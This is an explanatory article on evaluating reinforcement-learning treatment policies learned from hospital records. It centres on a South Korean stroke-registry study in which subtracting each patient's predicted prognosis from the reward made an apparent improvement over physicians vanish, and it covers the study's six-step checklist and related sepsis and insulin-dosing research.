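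Jeter and colleagues (2019) criticised the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noting that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the physicians did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug estimate counts only the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy could not have benefited in the same way, because it gave more vasopressors than physicians did. This rules out one form of the bias, but patients whose treatment happens to match a more active policy may also be unusual. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues added that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

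Prospective testing has been limited. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study in two British hospital trusts in which the system ran in "shadow mode", without showing its recommendations to the doctors on duty. A second study was meant to test it at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, to prepare for a large randomised trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* still lists that study as not yet enrolling, and AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* says its registration was last updated in February 2023. Nobody appears to have published results from that study or from a randomised trial.

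### The stroke registry

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) applied offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from a log, to drugs given after a stroke caused by a blocked blood vessel. The records came from a registry of 129,033 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis used 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018.

The policy chose among six treatments, first in the acute phase and again at discharge. At discharge, 59% of patients had received two antiplatelet drugs, 16% an anticoagulant with a statin, and 15% an antiplatelet drug with a statin. Only 2.5% had received an anticoagulant alone, and 1.7% an antiplatelet drug alone. Another 6% had received none of these.

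The outcome was disability three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). If $Y$ is that score, the standard final reward was

$$r = -\frac{Y}{6} - 0.3\cdot[\text{died}] + 0.1\cdot[Y \le 1]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A smaller reward reflected the change in stroke severity over the first 24 hours, but about 80% of records lacked that measurement.

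Rhee first compared five families of algorithms on a larger group of patients, using the same reward for all of them. Three estimated action values while staying close to the log, one was a Decision Transformer, and one imitated the physicians. None showed an improvement over the physicians. Rhee then tried 14 reward designs in all, but used only conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, for the main reward comparisons.

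With the standard reward, the learned policy appeared to outperform the physicians by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty of 0.2 for patients whose stroke score worsened by at least four points within 72 hours, the apparent improvement rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

Both figures are small. One point on the disability scale equals about 0.167 in reward, so even the larger figure is about 0.06 of a point. With a correction for testing 14 rewards, only the second result would have remained statistically significant.

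### Fitted Q-evaluation

Rhee estimated these improvements with fitted Q-evaluation, which predicts the return of a policy that no longer changes. For a policy $\pi$, it repeatedly fits a function $\hat Q$ to the target

$$r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

Unlike Q-learning's target, this one uses the value of whatever $\pi$ would actually do next, not the highest estimated value. With two decisions, the calculation works as follows:

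1. Fit a model that predicts the final reward from the patient's state and the discharge treatment.
2. For each patient, use this model to estimate the value of the discharge treatment that $\pi$ would choose.
3. Fit a second model that predicts this value, plus any earlier reward, from the patient's state on admission and the acute treatment.
4. Average the second model's predictions over all patients, using the acute treatments that $\pi$ would choose.

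The evaluator estimates the value of the learned policy and of the physicians' policy, then subtracts one from the other. Fitted Q-evaluation uses every record, but it still needs good coverage, accurate models and no hidden confounding.

A quicker method is to read the policy's value directly off the trained model, but the optimizer's curse inflates that value. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that the direct method gave values 5 to 131 times as large as fitted Q-evaluation did. Such ratios can become very large when the smaller value is close to zero, so they show that the direct values are unreliable but can't be used to correct results from other studies.

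Rhee nevertheless suggests, while calling it speculative, that published improvements of 0.10 to 0.32 might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003. That range uses only the largest ratio, and dividing by 5 instead would leave 0.02 to 0.06. According to Rhee's summary table, the three well-known papers that Rhee criticises also did not rely on direct values. The AI Clinician and a 2025 study of coronary artery disease used propensity weighting, and *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, by Choi, Oh and colleagues, used matching.

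Propensity weighting was not a realistic alternative for the stroke policy. Its effective sample size was about 94 patients out of 44,894, or 0.21%.

### Subtracting the expected outcome

A patient who arrives with a severe stroke will probably have a poor score three months later, whatever the treatment. The standard reward therefore reflects how ill the patient was on arrival as well as any effect of treatment. Severity also influences which drugs physicians choose, and Rhee calls the resulting problem reward-embedded confounding.

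To test for it, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability score from 743 features recorded at baseline, leaving out the treatments. Each prediction came from a model trained on other patients. The predictions explained 70% of the variance in the scores. The new final reward was

$$r = -\frac{Y - \hat f(x_0)}{6}$$

where $\hat f(x_0)$ is the predicted score for a patient with features $x_0$. Suppose one patient has a predicted score of 4 and ends at 3, while another has a predicted score of 1 and ends at 2. The standard reward is −0.50 for the first and −0.33 for the second. After the subtraction, the first gets +0.17 for doing better than expected and the second gets −0.17. Across all patients, the correlation between the final reward and initial severity fell from −0.52 to −0.05.

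Early deterioration also depends on initial severity, so Rhee predicted it in the same way and subtracted the prediction from the penalty. The estimated improvement then almost disappeared:

| Reward | Estimated improvement | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 | 0.048 |
| With penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Prognosis subtracted from the outcome | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 | 0.132 |
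| Prognosis subtracted from the outcome and the penalty | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 | 0.291 |

The same happened with disability after one year, which the registry recorded for 35,744 patients. The improvement was 0.0133 (p = 0.001) with the raw outcome and −0.0004 (p = 0.843) after the subtraction.

Rhee also tested the two subtractions separately. Adjusting the final outcome but not the penalty lowered the estimate from +0.0101 to −0.0065, with an interval entirely below zero. A negative estimate would mean that the policy was worse than the physicians, but the sign changes so easily that the estimate is weak evidence either way.

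### Why the subtraction changed the estimate

In an exact evaluation, subtracting a prognosis would make no difference. The prediction depends only on the patient's condition at the start, so it adds the same amount to the value of both policies. If $Y_\pi$ is the score under the learned policy and $Y_\mu$ the score under the physicians' policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{Y_\pi-\hat f(x_0)}{6}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{Y_\mu-\hat f(x_0)}{6}\right] = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[Y_\mu]}{6}$$

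The prediction cancels out, just as a valid baseline cancels out of the average policy-gradient update, so severity in the reward does not by itself explain the apparent improvement.

The fitting must also have gone wrong somewhere. The evaluation models may have adjusted poorly for severity, in which case removing most of it from the reward would have made their task easier. The prognosis model also used 743 features, while the policy and its evaluation used 421, so the subtraction may have removed confounding by factors missing from the evaluation. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the new reward dropped the separate terms for death and for a very good recovery, and because training on a different reward can produce a different policy.

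Rhee's experiment does not separate these explanations, but the subtraction is still a useful test. If nothing else changes, subtracting a prediction based on the patient's initial condition should leave a reliable estimate for a fixed policy about the same. A large change suggests that the evaluation has not adjusted properly for how ill the patients were.

### Why the E-value gave no warning

The E-value is a common check for unmeasured confounding. It states how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, the formula is

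$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

If a treatment appears to double the chance of recovery, the E-value is about 3.4. This means a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least 3.4 with both treatment and recovery to account for the whole effect.

The improvement of 0.0101 had a high E-value, 18.37, but a high E-value does not protect against poor adjustment for a recorded factor. Rhee explains that the E-value concerns factors missing from the data, whereas initial severity was in the data and affected the result through the reward.

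The way Rhee calculated the figure is also a problem. An E-value needs a risk ratio, but the improvement was a difference in average reward. Rhee converted it with

$$RR = \exp\left(\frac{|\text{improvement}|}{\text{standard error}}\right)$$

This measures how precise the estimate is, not how large the effect is. It turns a difference of about 0.06 of a disability point into a risk ratio of 9.4. The E-value also depends on how many repetitions of the analysis count as independent. It is 18 with three and 302 with fifteen. Rhee calls the conversion non-standard and says it probably overstates the risk ratio.

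A more common approximation for numerical outcomes is $RR \approx \exp(0.91d)$, where $d$ is the difference measured in standard deviations. Disability scores in the registry had a standard deviation of 1.7, so $d$ is about 0.036 and the E-value about 1.2. This low E-value would have been a warning, because a hidden factor that raised both the chance of a treatment and the risk of a poor outcome by a fifth could explain the whole improvement.

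### The six-step checklist

Rhee turned the study into a procedure for evaluating treatment policies learned from records:

1. **Use fitted Q-evaluation.** If values read directly off the trained model are at least twice as large, do not interpret them on their own.
2. **Check whether propensity weighting is usable.** Rhee requires an effective sample size of at least 10% of the patients. The stroke policy had 0.21%.
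3. **Calculate an E-value.** A low one is a reason for doubt, but a high one does not settle the matter.
4. **Subtract the expected outcome from the reward and repeat the evaluation.** The prediction must not use the treatments, and the evaluator should check that it is accurate and well calibrated.
5. **Ask the same question without reinforcement learning.** A simpler causal method should point in the same direction.
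6. **Test whether differences between subgroups are stable.** Treat any that remain as ideas for a trial.

For the fifth step, Rhee fitted one outcome model to patients who received statins and another to those who did not. The estimated benefit of statins fell from 0.0355 to 0.0088 after Rhee subtracted the prognosis. Among patients who had a realistic chance of either choice, it fell to 0.0029. These effects were still statistically significant, so the simpler method found a small benefit where fitted Q-evaluation found none. A separate analysis of 32,583 patients found no significant reduction in repeat ischemic strokes in any of three treatment comparisons, although statins and dual antiplatelet treatment were associated with fewer deaths.

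The sixth step removed the apparent finding that hospitals whose physicians agreed less with the policy had more to gain from it. The correlation across the 20 hospitals had been −0.50, and after the full subtraction it was −0.03. The estimated effect of statins was still 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones. Rhee proposes studying this difference in a randomised trial.

According to Rhee, none of the three earlier papers reported fitted Q-evaluation or the last three steps. Their results are therefore untested in these respects, but not necessarily wrong. Rhee derived the checklist from the stroke study, and nobody has yet validated it on other data. An evaluator who adopts it should base the E-value on the size of the effect.

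### What the null result leaves open

The interval around the final estimate runs from about −0.002 to 0.007, so it still includes the original improvement of 0.0069. Rhee calculates that, after the outcome adjustment, the study could reliably detect an improvement of about 0.006, or roughly 4% of a disability point. It might miss a smaller benefit that could still matter across a country's stroke patients. The exact p-values are also less certain because they come from 15 evaluations that share many of the same patients.

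Subtracting the prognosis may also remove some of a treatment's real benefit. If physicians nearly always give a helpful drug to a certain kind of patient, the predicted outcome for those patients already includes the drug's effect. The loss arises when an analysis compares the adjusted outcomes of treated and untreated patients without adjusting again for their features. Rhee added known treatment effects to synthetic outcomes and recovered only 74% to 77% of the added effects. A separate calculation put the loss at 27%. Correcting the estimate of 0.0033 for a 27% loss raises it to only 0.0045.

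The setting also left the policy little to improve. The hospitals were specialised and largely followed the guidelines, and over 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, received an anticoagulant. About 98% of the features were practically the same at both decisions, so a method designed for sequences had little new information at discharge. A policy with hourly measurements, or one that decided on other treatments, might do better.

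The evidence comes from one registry and one author, an employee of the medical AI company JLK. Outside researchers need the registry's permission to repeat the analysis on the patient data.

### Studies that point the other way

Some recent clinical studies report much larger benefits. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients in California to train a rule for when to add the drug vasopressin to the standard treatment for septic shock. They tested the rule on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while 31% actually received it. The adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when physicians' decisions matched the rule.

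This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the AI Clinician. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for changes in each patient's condition over time, calculated E-values, and ran tests with outcomes that the treatment could not plausibly affect, such as whether a death fell in an odd or even time block. But physicians may have seen signs of severity that were not in the records. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, reports that patients who were sicker when they started vasopressin died more often, and attributes survival to severity at that point, not to the exact timing. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this rule, so a new trial is needed.

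Another option is to change the source of the reward. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) learned a reward for sepsis treatment from clinicians' notes, which describe recovery and response to treatment in more detail than a record of survival does. Their policy had better estimated recovery than policies trained on outcomes, with similar mortality. But the clinicians who wrote the notes could see how each patient was progressing, so the problem of biased judges returns.

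Learned policies for insulin dosing have come closer to a fair test. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports higher estimated rewards than clinicians achieved, by 1.29 at the original hospital and 0.39 in outside records. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a trial in which the policy was used to treat 16 patients. Their average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, but the trial had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the fall was due to the policy.

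*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) describes a randomised trial that compared an AI dosing system with senior physicians. The trial involved 149 adults at three centres and found the system no worse than the physicians, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025). Because the trial tested the complete system, it is not evidence for any particular training method.

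Glucose is easier to study than mortality because each dose has a measurable effect within hours, while deaths are rarer and depend on many decisions. If a sepsis policy lowered mortality from 20% to 18%, a trial would need about 2,100 patients in each group to have a 95% chance of recording a lower death rate in the policy's group.
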